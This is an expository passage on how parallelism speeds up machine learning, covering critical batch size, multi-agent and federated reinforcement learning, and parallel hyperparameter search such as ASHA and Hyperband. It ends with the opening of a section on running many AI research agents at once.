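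This growth is a reason to start with small batches and enlarge them. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that a run of the smaller OLMo model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps when its batch size followed the measured critical size. Developers of large models already enlarge batches by hand. Llama 3's grew from 4 million tokens (word fragments) to 16 million, and MiniMax-01's from 16 million to 128 million. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) offers another explanation of why this works. In models with up to a billion parameters, gradients became noisier the further the weights were from their starting values, even when the experimenters moved the weights at random instead of training the model.

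The critical batch size also differs between training runs, and it depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical size as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would if steps fell in exact proportion to batch size. Increasing model and data together tenfold raised the critical size about threefold, while increasing the model tenfold with the data fixed raised it by only about 22%. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different kind of model, where the critical number of steps did not depend on model size and grew more slowly than the amount of data.

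The critical batch size depends on the training method and on how "critical" is defined. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' result as a formula, in which the critical batch is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens, or about 1.2 million tokens for a run on 10.4 billion. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used a different training method with the same amount of data. It found that batches of 2 million tokens raised the loss by at most 0.004, and concluded that even these were below the critical size. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a 20% increase in steps may change the final loss too little to be noticeable in such a test.

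Reinforcement learning of language models, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, has a similar limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested GRPO, a common method of this kind, and found that runs with smaller batches made about the same progress per sample, so enlarging the batch reduced the number of steps nearly in proportion. This pattern did not hold for batches of 2,048 and 4,096.

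Because the critical batch grows more slowly than the data, larger training runs need more sequential steps even when they use as much parallel hardware as they efficiently can. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a run on 1 billion tokens has a critical batch of about 390,000 tokens and takes about 2,600 steps, while a run on 100 billion tokens has a critical batch of 3.4 million and takes about 30,000 steps. The larger run can process nearly nine times as much text at once but still needs more than 11 times as many steps.

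## How well do many reinforcement learning agents explore together?

In a bandit problem, each experiment is one choice followed by one reward. In reinforcement learning, each choice also changes what the learner can do next. An agent starts in a state, such as a robot's position and speed. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. After H steps the episode ends. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state at every step, and the agent aims to find the policy with the highest average total reward. One experiment is one episode, so T is the number of episodes, and the benchmark for regret is the best policy instead of the best arm.

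More agents can run more episodes at once, but they don't make an episode shorter. If an episode has 100 steps of one second each, its outcome takes at least 100 seconds to observe. Agents may also need several rounds of episodes before they reach the states worth studying.

### Reaching distant states

In a simple example, the only reward lies beyond the last of 100 junctions in a row. Each junction has two exits, one leading to the next junction and the other to a dead end. A single agent that guesses wrong at a junction takes the other exit next time. It guesses wrong at about half the junctions, so it needs about 50 episodes to reach the reward.

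A million agents that start together can try every combination of exits at about the first 20 junctions, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Each further round gets them past another 20, so they need five rounds to pass all 100. Using a million times as many agents therefore makes the search only ten times faster. The problem has the same structure as searching the sorted list, but with 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes instead of a million entries.

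If agents can start at any junction they like, a hundred agents can each test one exit at a different junction and finish in a single step. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, note that one batch is enough for any problem with few states and actions if the learner can sample every state directly. The learner tries each action equally often in each state, estimates where the actions lead, and calculates the best policy from those estimates. A simulator may let the learner start from any state, but a doctor cannot return a patient to the state they were in before treatment.

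Without such resets, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that keeping regret proportional to √T takes at least order

H / log_A(T) + log log T

rounds, where A is the number of actions. The second term is the one from bandit problems, and the first is the cost of finding the way. They also give an algorithm that needs order H + log log T rounds. For 100 steps, two actions and a million episodes, the two formulas give about 9 and 104 rounds, ignoring constants, so the true requirement could be well below what the algorithm uses.

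The algorithm's regret bound is also informative only for enormous experiments. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, its leading term is √(SAH³T), but its other terms contain high powers of S, A and H. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 10²⁵ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### How rarely the policy has to change

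Sometimes the hard part is changing the policy. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, give the example of medicine, where experts may have to approve every new treatment policy before anyone uses it. They measure switching cost by counting how many entries of the policy change during learning, where an entry is the action for one state at one step.

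Bai and colleagues use a version of Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the total reward, Q, that will follow each action in each state. Like an upper-confidence-bound rule, it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The agent keeps two copies of these estimates. It updates one after every episode but acts on the other, which it refreshes only occasionally. With ten steps per episode, it refreshes an estimate on each of roughly the first 1,000 visits, and after that only when the number of visits has grown by about half a percent. By the millionth visit it has made about 2,500 refreshes.

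The total number of changes is at most of order H³SA log T, and the regret grows at the same rate as for ordinary Q-learning. Bai and colleagues also prove that any method making at most HSA/2 changes can lose at least a quarter of the maximum possible reward. This is because an agent has to try the actions to find out which are good, and each trial of a new action requires a change. In a problem with ten steps, 100 states and four actions, HSA/2 is 2,000 changes.

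Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduced log T to log log T. They count how often the whole policy changes, and show that order HSA log log T changes are sufficient and necessary for regret proportional to √T. Their method adapts arm elimination from bandits. All the policies act in the same environment, so the learner can estimate where each action leads and use those estimates to evaluate every policy. Testing each policy separately would be impractical, since ten states, ten steps and two actions already allow 2¹⁰⁰ policies. For a million episodes, the method has four stages of about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 579,000 episodes. After each stage, it discards policies that are clearly worse than the best.

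Agents can follow many different policies in one round, so the number of policy changes can differ from the number of rounds. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a survey, gives the number of rounds for this method as order H log log T. The factor of H arises because each stage explores the episode one step at a time. The survey also describes a version that explores in 2H rounds without knowing the rewards, and can then find a good policy for any rewards specified later. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' method changes policy rarely but may do so after any episode, so it cannot fix its batches in advance.

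### When there are too many states to list

Most practical problems have far too many states for a learner to visit them all. Learners therefore commonly describe each state and action by n features and assume that the total future reward is a weighted sum of them. In a linear bandit, a learner can find the weights by asking n suitable questions all at once, provided the answers are exact. Johnson and colleagues show that this approach can fail in reinforcement learning, even if the learner may ask about any state and gets exact answers.

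An answer describes only one step, but the learner has to estimate the value of everything that follows. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, where γ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner asks about a state with a component of 0.45 along some unknown direction in feature space. If the next state has a component of 0.5 along that direction, its discounted contribution is also 0.45. The two cancel, so the answer gives no information about that direction's weight.

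Features have length at most 1, so this cancellation is possible unless the component exceeds 0.9. In high dimensions, a query chosen without knowing the direction will almost never have a component that large, as with the hidden directions in convex optimisation. Johnson and colleagues construct environments in which, after a round with a number of queries polynomial in n, about n^(1/4) directions remain completely unmeasured. The learner can aim the next round at those, but about n^(1/16) will still remain. The number of rounds must therefore grow at least as fast as log log n.

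This growth is extremely slow. With a million features, the formula gives 32 unmeasured directions after one round and about two after the next. The theorem shows that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every n, but it does not show that realistic problems need many. It also assumes episodes that never end and an infinite set of actions. Johnson and colleagues do not know whether log log n rounds are sufficient. A construction that left a constant fraction of the directions unmeasured after each round would raise the required number of rounds to order log n.

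### Dividing up the exploration

The batched methods above plan each round centrally. In many systems, agents instead act at their own pace and share what they observe. In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018) asked how such agents should explore and found that two obvious methods can fail badly.

One approach is for every agent to be optimistic and act as if the environment were the most rewarding one consistent with the data. Agents with the same data then make the same choice. In one test environment, each agent picks one of ten chains and follows it for five steps, with no chance to switch. Only the last step gives a reward, and the agents are slightly more uncertain about the reward on chain ten than on chain nine, and so on down. All the optimistic agents therefore choose chain ten until the first result arrives. If 100 agents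 take their steps at random times, about 70 have already committed to it by then. The rest then all choose the same other chain. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy found that 100,000 optimistic agents were needed to match the average regret of 100 agents that spread out.

Random choice spreads agents out, but it can also keep each one from following a consistent plan. In Thompson sampling, an agent randomly draws a plausible environment and acts as if it were the real one. It could draw again at every step to use the newest data. A second test environment, a line of 100 positions, shows the problem with doing so. Agents start in the middle. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a loss of 100, but the agents don't know which is which. Every other move gives a small loss. Once one agent reaches either end, all of them know which end has the reward.

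An agent that makes a new random draw at each step is equally likely to go left or right, so it wanders around the middle. In the 150 steps allowed, it typically gets only about 12 positions from the start, and its chance of reaching an end is about one in 10,000. In the simulations, adding more of these agents did not reduce the average regret. Optimistic agents do well here because they all head for the nearer end, and reaching either end gives the answer.

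Dimakopoulou and Van Roy concluded that agents exploring together need three properties. Adaptivity means using new data as soon as it arrives. Commitment means carrying through a plan that takes several steps to pay off. Diversity means that different agents investigate different things.

Their method, seed sampling, provides all three by fixing each agent's randomness at the start. In the ten-chain environment, an agent draws one random number z for each chain and keeps it. At any moment, it values the chain at

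average estimate + z × uncertainty

where the estimate and the uncertainty come from everyone's data. Suppose that the agents begin with an estimate of 0 and an uncertainty of 10. An agent with z = 2 values the chain at 20, while one with z = −1 values it at −10, so they go to different places. If a third agent then reports a reward of 5, with a measurement error of about 1, the two valuations become roughly 7 and 4. Without new data, neither agent changes its mind.

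On the line of 100 positions, each agent's seed sends it left or right, with about half going each way. They keep going until one of them reaches an end. The others then turn round if necessary, and 150 steps are enough for even an agent that has almost reached the wrong end to get to the other end. With more agents, the fastest one arrives sooner and the rest have wasted fewer steps.

In a harder test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through random networks of 100 points. Optimistic agents had 49.9% more regret than seed-sampling agents, and agents that drew a new sample at every step had 191% more. Here, inconsistent exploration increased regret more than duplicated work did. Teams of language-model agents can also duplicate each other's work, although their similarity comes from shared training rather than a deterministic rule.

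### Seed sampling with neural networks

These tests used small environments where agents could keep a separate estimate for each state or connection. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended the method to neural networks that estimate the value of actions. All agents store their experience in a shared memory. Each network starts from its own random weights and adds its own small random error to every reward in the memory before training on it. The network's error for each record never changes, so it always trains on the same altered reward for that record. Large teams share at most 30 networks, with each agent assigned to one at random, and this did not seem to reduce performance much.

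Dimakopoulou and colleagues tested this on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The agents have to swing the pole up and balance it near the centre of the track, and they receive no reward until they succeed. For comparison, 100 agents used a standard deep Q-network, taking the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. None of them received any reward in 30 seconds of simulated time, or 3,000 actions. Agents with seeds learned to balance the pole within that time, and did better on average as their number grew.

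Occasional random actions are a weak baseline for this task because swinging up a pole takes a long run of coordinated pushes. The result shows that adding agents can be useless without commitment, but it doesn't show that seed sampling beats every other way of coordinating them. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy also had no theory of how fast regret falls as agents are added.

Both papers assume that every agent faces an identical environment. In *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chan and Chen (2024) consider agents whose environments differ, such as pendulums in different winds. Their method estimates a hidden quantity for each environment from sample data, and gives each agent more training data from environments that resemble its own. They report faster learning on pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks. With real robots, pooling data from machines with different wear or loads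 could train each one for average conditions rather than its own.

### Proven speed-ups and the communication they need

In 2015, Guo and Brunskill gave an early guarantee for agents that learn in parallel. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") criterion, which limits the total number of clearly suboptimal actions the agents take. The main term of this limit does not depend on the number of agents, so each agent's share of the mistakes is inversely proportional to the size of the team until the team becomes very large. The agents communicate after every step.

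Bai and colleagues' agents communicate only between episodes. With P machines, their method finds a policy within ε of the best in about

H³SA + H⁴SA / (ε²P)

rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, where each machine runs one episode per round. The second term is the learning that machines can share. The first is roughly the number of policy changes, each of which can interrupt a round and waste part of it. The table gives the result for ten steps, 100 states, four actions and an ε of 0.1.

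| Machines | Rounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 million | 1 |
| 10 | 40 million | 10 |
| 100 | 4.4 million | 91 |
| 1,000 | 800,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 440,000 | 910 |

Adding more machines cannot raise this speed-up much above 1,000. The speed-up has the same form as Amdahl's law, with H³SA as the serial part. But the limit is specific to this method, because Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can use far fewer rounds when each one contains enough episodes.

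Federated Q-learning reduces how much the agents have to send. Each agent learns from its own experience, and a server periodically averages their estimates and sends back the result. With order-optimal methods, the experience each agent needs falls in inverse proportion to the number of agents, which is a linear speed-up. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on how often agents must communicate to achieve this, and reports that Salgia and Chi's 2024 algorithm matches it. Averaging reduces the random error in the agents' estimates but not a bias they all share. Agents that rarely communicate have to keep both kinds of error low on their own, which takes more experience.

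Larger teams do not necessarily need more communication rounds. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) proves a linear speed-up for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, with the number of rounds independent of the number of agents. *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-learning* (2025) reports simulations with two, four, six and eight agents, each running ten million episodes, in which the number of rounds grew with the logarithm of the number of episodes, at nearly the same rate for every team size. The environment had only two states, two actions and two steps, so the simulations check the theory but don't indicate how many rounds a practical system would need.

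*Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers problems with n features per state and action. If each of P agents runs T episodes, the number of exchanges is at most about

(nH / log 2) × log(1 + PT/n)

plus a term that depends on a tuning parameter. For 20 features, ten steps, 100 agents and 10,000 episodes each, this is about 3,100 exchanges. Ten times as many agents would raise it by only about a fifth.

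The federated method sends a total amount of data that grows with the logarithm of T, whereas sharing every raw observation requires an amount proportional to T. But each exchange involves about PHn² numbers, or 400,000 in this example, so the 3,100 exchanges send over a billion numbers, compared with about ten million for the raw observations. Ignoring constants, the federated method sends less only after about two million episodes per agent. In shorter runs, its advantage is that agents can keep their raw data private.

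### Simulated robots and stale training data

A physics simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once and start each copy in any state the programmer chooses. If the programmer knows which states are useful, the agent doesn't have to explore to reach them. The policy updates must still happen one after another. Suppose each update uses 100,000 steps of experience. One robot would have to take all 100,000 steps itself, while 4,000 copies would take 25 steps each. With 100,000 copies, each would take a single step, and the agent would have to rely on its own estimates for everything that happens afterwards. Adding more copies would only enlarge the batch, and larger batches eventually stop helping, as in other neural network training.

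Reinforcement learning of language models has a different bottleneck, which is the wait for the slowest answers. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the trainer updates the model. Suppose an answer takes one minute on average but the longest in each batch takes five. If the machines have to wait for the whole batch, they stand idle about 80% of the time. Asynchronous training avoids this by starting a new answer whenever one finishes and updating the model whenever enough graded answers have arrived. In this example, it could produce answers up to five times faster. But the model may have changed several times while it was writing a five-minute answer, so some of the training data is stale.

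Unlike delays in bandit problems, stale data leaves a batch with answers in the wrong proportions. Each answer's grade is still correct, but the updated model would write that answer more or less often than the old one did. The trainer can correct this by weighting each answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

These weights can become extreme. If the new model gives each token in an answer a 1% higher probability, a 100-token answer gets a weight of 2.7, but a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 21,000 and dominates the batch. Trainers can cap the weights, which keeps the updates stable but leaves some of the error uncorrected. Stale data is therefore hardest to correct for long answers, which are also where asynchronous training saves the most time.

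## How far does parallel hyperparameter search shorten machine learning research?

Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose its hyperparameters, the values that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the network's weights. Researchers find good values largely by trial and error, and each trial is a training run. With enough computers, a parallel search can find a good combination in about the time of one full run. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to judge the candidates from shorter runs or smaller models, and sometimes pick the wrong one as a result.

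### Random search and successive halving

The simplest method, random search, draws settings (complete combinations of hyperparameter values) at random and trains a model with each. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call this "embarrassingly parallel", because no run depends on another's result. Suppose 1% of all settings are good. A random sample of 300 then contains at least one good setting 95% of the time, and 300 computers can test the whole sample in the time one run takes. But about 297 of those runs fully train a model with a poor setting.

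The error after a few epochs (passes through the training data) often separates the best hyperparameter settings from the worst, according to *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband*, part of the documentation for the tuning library Syne Tune. Successive halving therefore trains every setting briefly, keeps the best share, trains those for longer, and repeats. *Hyper-Tune* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that starts with 27 settings and keeps a third at each level, with one unit of training equal to eight epochs.

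| Level | Settings | Units of training per setting | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The search uses 108 units, while training all 27 settings in full would use 729. If the survivors resume from saved checkpoints, the total falls to 81. The search still takes at least as long as one full run, because the winner must train for all 27 units. The saved computing lets the same machines test about nine times as many settings over a long search.

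The method resembles the elimination methods for finding the best arm, except that training for longer changes the model, while repeating a trial gives a more accurate estimate of the same average. A setting's score after one unit of training can therefore be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to its score after 27 units.

Hyperband guards against misleading early scores by running successive halving from several starting points. In the same example, it starts 27 settings at one unit, 12 at three units, six at nine units and four at the full 27. Without checkpoints, these four searches use 423 units and test 49 settings. Repeating only the first, most aggressive search would test about 106 settings with the same number of units, so the protection more than halves the number of settings tested.

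### Promoting settings without waiting

In successive halving, a good setting cannot continue training until every other setting at its level has finished. Syne Tune's *Asynchronous Successive Halving* describes a search that starts with 243 settings and keeps the best third at each level. Before an excellent setting can train beyond 27 epochs, the search has to finish four levels, which takes 729 epochs of training in total, even if runs resume from checkpoints. If 27 computers share the work at equal speed, this takes as long as 39 epochs on one computer, whereas training the excellent setting alone would take 27. The delay becomes much worse when some runs are slow, because a level cannot finish before its slowest run.

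Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2020), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed this wait with the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, ASHA. Whenever a computer, or worker, becomes free, ASHA starts at the highest level and looks for a setting that ranks in the top share of those finished so far at its level. If it finds one, it promotes it immediately. If it finds none, the worker starts a new random setting at the lowest level.

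Suppose two workers test settings A, B, C and D, and half advance from each level. The levels end after one, two and four hours of training, but C is a large network that takes four times as long to reach each one. After the first level, the errors are 30% for A, 40% for B, 25% for C and 20% for D, and D's error remains the lowest after that.

| Hours | Synchronous: worker 1 | Synchronous: worker 2 | ASHA: worker 1 | ASHA: worker 2 |
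|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A, level 1 | B, level 1 | A, level 1 | B, level 1 |
| 1–2 | C, level 1 | D, level 1 | A, level 2 | C, level 1 |
| 2–3 | C, level 1 | idle | D, level 1 | C, level 1 |
| 3–4 | C, level 1 | idle | D, level 2 | C, level 1 |
| 4–5 | C, level 1 | idle | D, level 3 | C, level 1 |
| 5–6 | C, level 2 | D, level 2 | D, level 3 | C, level 2 |
| 6–9 | C, level 2 | idle | new settings | C, level 2 |
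| 9–11 | D, level 3 | idle | new settings | new settings |

ASHA finishes training D after six hours, while the synchronous search takes 11. A synchronous search could fill the idle hours by starting another group of settings, but D would still wait for C.

ASHA wrongly promotes A after the first hour, when B is the only other setting with a result. Once all four results are in, the top half is C and D. The mistake wastes one hour of one worker's time. Li and colleagues argue informally that among n settings at the first level, about √n are wrongly promoted. ASHA therefore suits large searches better than small ones. If a quarter of the settings advance, about 10 of the 25 promotions are wrong in a search of 100 settings, but only about 100 of the 2,500 are wrong in a search of 10,000.

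With enough workers and saved checkpoints, ASHA can produce its first fully trained model in the time of one full run. Without checkpoints, a setting has to start again at each level, which raises the total time, but never to more than two full runs. If the levels last a ninth, a third and the whole of a full run, for example, the total is 1/9 + 1/3 + 1, or about 1.4 full runs.

### How well ASHA works

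Li and colleagues first tested ASHA on image-recognition networks with 25 workers. On one task, a single worker took nearly 400 minutes to get the error below 21%, and 25 workers were about ten times faster. The speed-up was limited because a single worker needed to try only a few hundred settings to find a good one. On a harder task, 25 workers cut the time to get below 23% from about 700 minutes to under 25, roughly in proportion to the number of workers. Full training runs on that task took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27, and ASHA did much better there than synchronous halving.

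Their largest test used 500 workers to tune nine hyperparameters of an LSTM language model, a type that predates today's models. They compared ASHA with Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, and averaged the results over five searches. ASHA found good settings in about the time one full training run takes. It brought perplexity, a measure of prediction error, below 80 about three times faster than Vizier did. Its best model reached 76.6, compared with a published result of 78.4 for a network the size of the largest in the search.

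However, Vizier ran without early stopping because that feature had a bug. Li and colleagues estimate that early stopping normally makes a Vizier search about three times faster, so its absence could account for the whole difference. Some settings also produced enormous perplexities, which disrupted the model Vizier uses to choose which settings to try next.

Later comparisons support ASHA's basic design but show room for improvement. In tests by Li, Shen and colleagues on neural network designs, even asynchronous random search beat synchronous Hyperband, so waiting for slow runs lost more time than stopping poor ones saved. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (Salinas, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) compared ASHA with methods that also use a model to pick promising settings. On 13 tasks, most of these methods were not statistically distinguishable from ASHA.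 The paper's own method, which allows for results that are much noisier for some settings than for others, was significantly better. All the searches used four workers, so they are little evidence about searches with hundreds of workers.

The gain from adding workers varies widely between tasks. The Hyper-Tune system was 146 times faster with 256 workers than with one on an artificial test function, but only 18 times faster with 64 workers on a data-classification task. These speed-ups are 57% and 28% of what they would be if speed rose in proportion to the number of workers.

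### Bayesian optimisation with many workers

Random search and ASHA both draw new settings without using earlier results. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the results so far and uses it to predict how well each untested setting will do and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests a setting that looks either good or informative. Franceschi and colleagues note that this usually takes far fewer training runs than random search but is inherently sequential, because each choice depends on earlier results. If 100 workers all used the same model to choose the best next setting, they would all choose the same one.

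One remedy is to fill in placeholder results for runs that have not finished. Suppose the search algorithm uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which picks the setting with the highest sum of predicted accuracy and uncertainty margin. Setting X scores 90 + 4 = 94, its close neighbour Y scores 89.5 + 4 = 93.5, and a distant setting Z scores 88 + 5 = 93. After sending X to a worker, the algorithm records a placeholder result of exactly 90% for it. The predictions stay the same, but the margins near X shrink. If Y's margin falls to 1.5, its score drops to 91, and the next worker gets Z.

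Desautels, Krause and Burdick, who developed this method in 2012, also showed that the imagined results make the model too confident, so the learner has to widen its margins by a factor of up to e^C, where C is the most information that the unfinished runs could provide about any one setting. The regret bound grows by about the same factor. If the learner first spreads enough experiments across the whole range of settings, C stays below a constant, whatever the batch size. Regret after a given number of experiments is then within a constant factor of the sequential bound, and wall-clock time falls almost in proportion to the number of workers.

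Hyper-Tune fills in each unfinished result with the median of all completed results instead of the model's own prediction. Near a promising setting, the median is usually worse than what the model predicts, so using it lowers the model's estimates there and sends the next worker further away.

Thompson sampling needs no imagined results, because each worker makes its own random draw and so tends to test a different setting. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in 2018 that n experiments shared among many workers do nearly as well as n experiments in sequence, again after a preliminary stage. They also found that workers should not wait for one another when run times vary. Giving workers different weights on uncertainty also varies the settings they test. In mlr-org's *Asynchronous Optimization Runtime Benchmarks*, this weight ranges from 0.1 to 10 across workers, and each worker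 sends its results to all the others.

These guarantees are of limited use when there are almost as many workers as experiments. Suppose 500 workers have time for 1,000 full runs of equal length. The first 500 runs start before the model has any data, and the other 500 start after its only update. A sequential learner would have updated the model 999 times. The preliminary stage that the proofs require could easily use up the whole budget, which would make the search little better than an evenly spread random one. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider model-based selection on its own unsuitable for very large parallel searches. Combining it with early stopping helps because short runs return results much sooner.

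### Changing settings during a run

Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets many rounds of feedback in the time of one training run. It trains a group of models side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. In Li and colleagues' version, 25 models train for 30,000 steps. Every 1,000 steps, each model in the bottom 20% copies the weights and hyperparameters of a randomly chosen model in the top 20%. It then usually multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and otherwise draws a new value at random. This gives 30 rounds of adaptation, whereas successive halving with the same run length and a reduction factor of four has only five levels.

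The result is a schedule of values that change during training, which can suit hyperparameters such as the learning rate. But the method cannot normally change the number or size of layers, because the copied weights would no longer fit. It also has no theoretical guarantee. Since it copies the models that are currently performing best, it can discard a setting that would have led to better results later.

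Li and colleagues found that ASHA beat population-based training on one of their two image tasks and roughly matched it on the other. When they used 16 processors to tune a language model, population-based training was ahead at first, but ASHA found a better final setting. ASHA's developers ran these comparisons on small networks.

### When early results mislead

Adding workers cannot make a full training run finish sooner if each run uses a fixed amount of hardware. Putting more processors on each run does shorten it, up to limits set by the critical batch size, but leaves fewer processors for testing other settings. Li and colleagues discuss an image network that takes 24 days to train on one older graphics processor. They estimate that up to 16 processors can share a run with at least 75% efficiency, which would cut the time to about two days. With 128 processors, a researcher could test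 128 settings in one round of 24 days, or about 96 settings in 12 rounds of two days. The second plan covers a quarter fewer settings, but the researcher can use the results of each round to choose the settings for the next.

A researcher who only needs to know which setting is best can sometimes stop before any run is complete. PASHA, a variant of ASHA, starts with a low limit on training time and raises it only if the ranking of settings still differs between the two longest training times reached so far. Syne Tune reports that PASHA is typically about three times faster than ASHA.

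Successive halving works only if the early ranking resembles the final one. Suppose a setting with a high learning rate has an error of 30% after one unit of training and 12% after 27 units, while a setting with a low rate has an error of 60% after one unit and 8% after 27. Successive halving would probably drop the low-rate setting at the first level, although it is better in the end. More workers would not prevent this, because the high-rate setting would still have the lower error in every early comparison.

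Some evidence suggests that early comparisons favour high learning rates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer training runs work best with lower peak learning rates. ASHA's default first level ends after 1/256 of a full run, so it may select rates that are too high for the whole run. The two cases are not quite the same, because a short run usually lowers its learning rate before it ends and an interrupted long run has not yet done so.

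Early scores can also contain almost no information. *Asynchronous Successive Halving*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes small image networks with low learning rates that have often not begun to learn after two epochs. These networks assign every image to the same one of ten classes, so their error is exactly 90%. When more than half the settings tie at this value, a rule that stops runs with an error above the median stops none of the tied runs. The textbook's solution is to rank runs by a continuous loss, which rarely produces ties.

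Hyper-Tune estimates how much early training a task requires. It compares the rankings at each level with those of fully trained settings, and favours the starting level that needs the least training while still predicting the final rankings well. It also reduces wrong promotions by waiting until a level has enough results. Li, Shen and colleagues tested both features on a recommendation system with more than a billion records, using ten workers for 48 hours. Compared with manual settings, Hyper-Tune improved accuracy by 0.87%, while ASHA reduced it by 0.05%. Misleading early scores did more harm than hasty promotions on this task, since Hyper-Tune's improvement fell to 0.54% without the choice of starting level and to 0.75% without the delay in promotion.

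### Moving settings from small models to large ones

Another way to avoid full runs is to search on a small model and use the best settings on a large one. This is especially important for the largest models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* points out that developers can typically train these only once at full size, which rules out a parallel search at that size.

The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model, so a rate tuned on a small model may not suit a large one. In a layer with ten times as many inputs, each output adds up ten times as many terms, so the same small change to every weight can move the output up to ten times as far. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, adjusts the learning rates and starting weights of different layers to cancel this effect. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a model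 with 40 million parameters and used the settings on one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

Researchers disagree about why learning rates transfer between models of different widths under μP. The method assumes certain relationships between the weights and the data as training proceeds. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that these hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, keeps the changes in models of different widths comparable. They conclude that μP acts mainly like a gradual increase in the learning rate early in training, and that other ways of producing this increase can largely replace it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026)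 also finds that the assumptions fail, but that learning rates still transfer well under μP. It reports that training becomes unstable when the learning rate is too low in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers.

For someone who only wants usable settings, the more important problem is that a large model is usually trained on more data than a small one, as well as being wider. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* found that under μP the best learning rate transferred across widths but not across training lengths. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes the development of a video model, reports that learning rates from a model with 30 million parameters needed little adjustment at 1 billion. Rates from runs of 1,000 steps also worked at 100,000 after a correction based on the square root of the run length, which in this case changes the rate by a factor of ten. The developers warn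 that the rule may not hold elsewhere. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) proposes transferring an "effective" learning rate instead, which depends on both the learning rate and the weight decay.

μP can also work poorly when models get deeper. In image-recognition tests in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), it worked well for wider models, but the accuracy of a substantially deeper one stalled midway through training. The tests also moved settings between data sets, which μP does not claim to support, and the paper used them to help argue for a rival method. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes reliable transfer as an open problem above about 128 sub-networks.

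Small models are therefore most useful for tuning a design that researchers already intend to build. They are less reliable for choosing between designs. *Towards Guided Descent* lists architecture, batch size and training length among the choices that μP does not guarantee will transfer to larger models. The best design among small models may not be the best at full size, and a developer who can afford only one full-size run cannot compare designs at that size.

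## Do more AI research agents working in parallel find better results?

An AI research agent is a language model that writes and runs its own code. It can redesign a model or invent a new algorithm, whereas hyperparameter search only chooses among settings that researchers have defined in advance. In recent experiments, running many agents on one problem at once usually led to better results, especially when the agents shared what they found, but the results improved far less than the number of experiments grew.

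Adding machines almost automatically raises throughput, the number of experiments the agents finish per hour. Progress, meaning a better result in the same time or the same result sooner, depends much more on how the agents work together.

### Keeping the best of N attempts

The simplest way to use N agents is to let each one work alone and keep the best result. This requires a reliable way to score results, such as a timer for a program or a checker for mathematical proofs. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is about

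μ + σ√(2 ln N).

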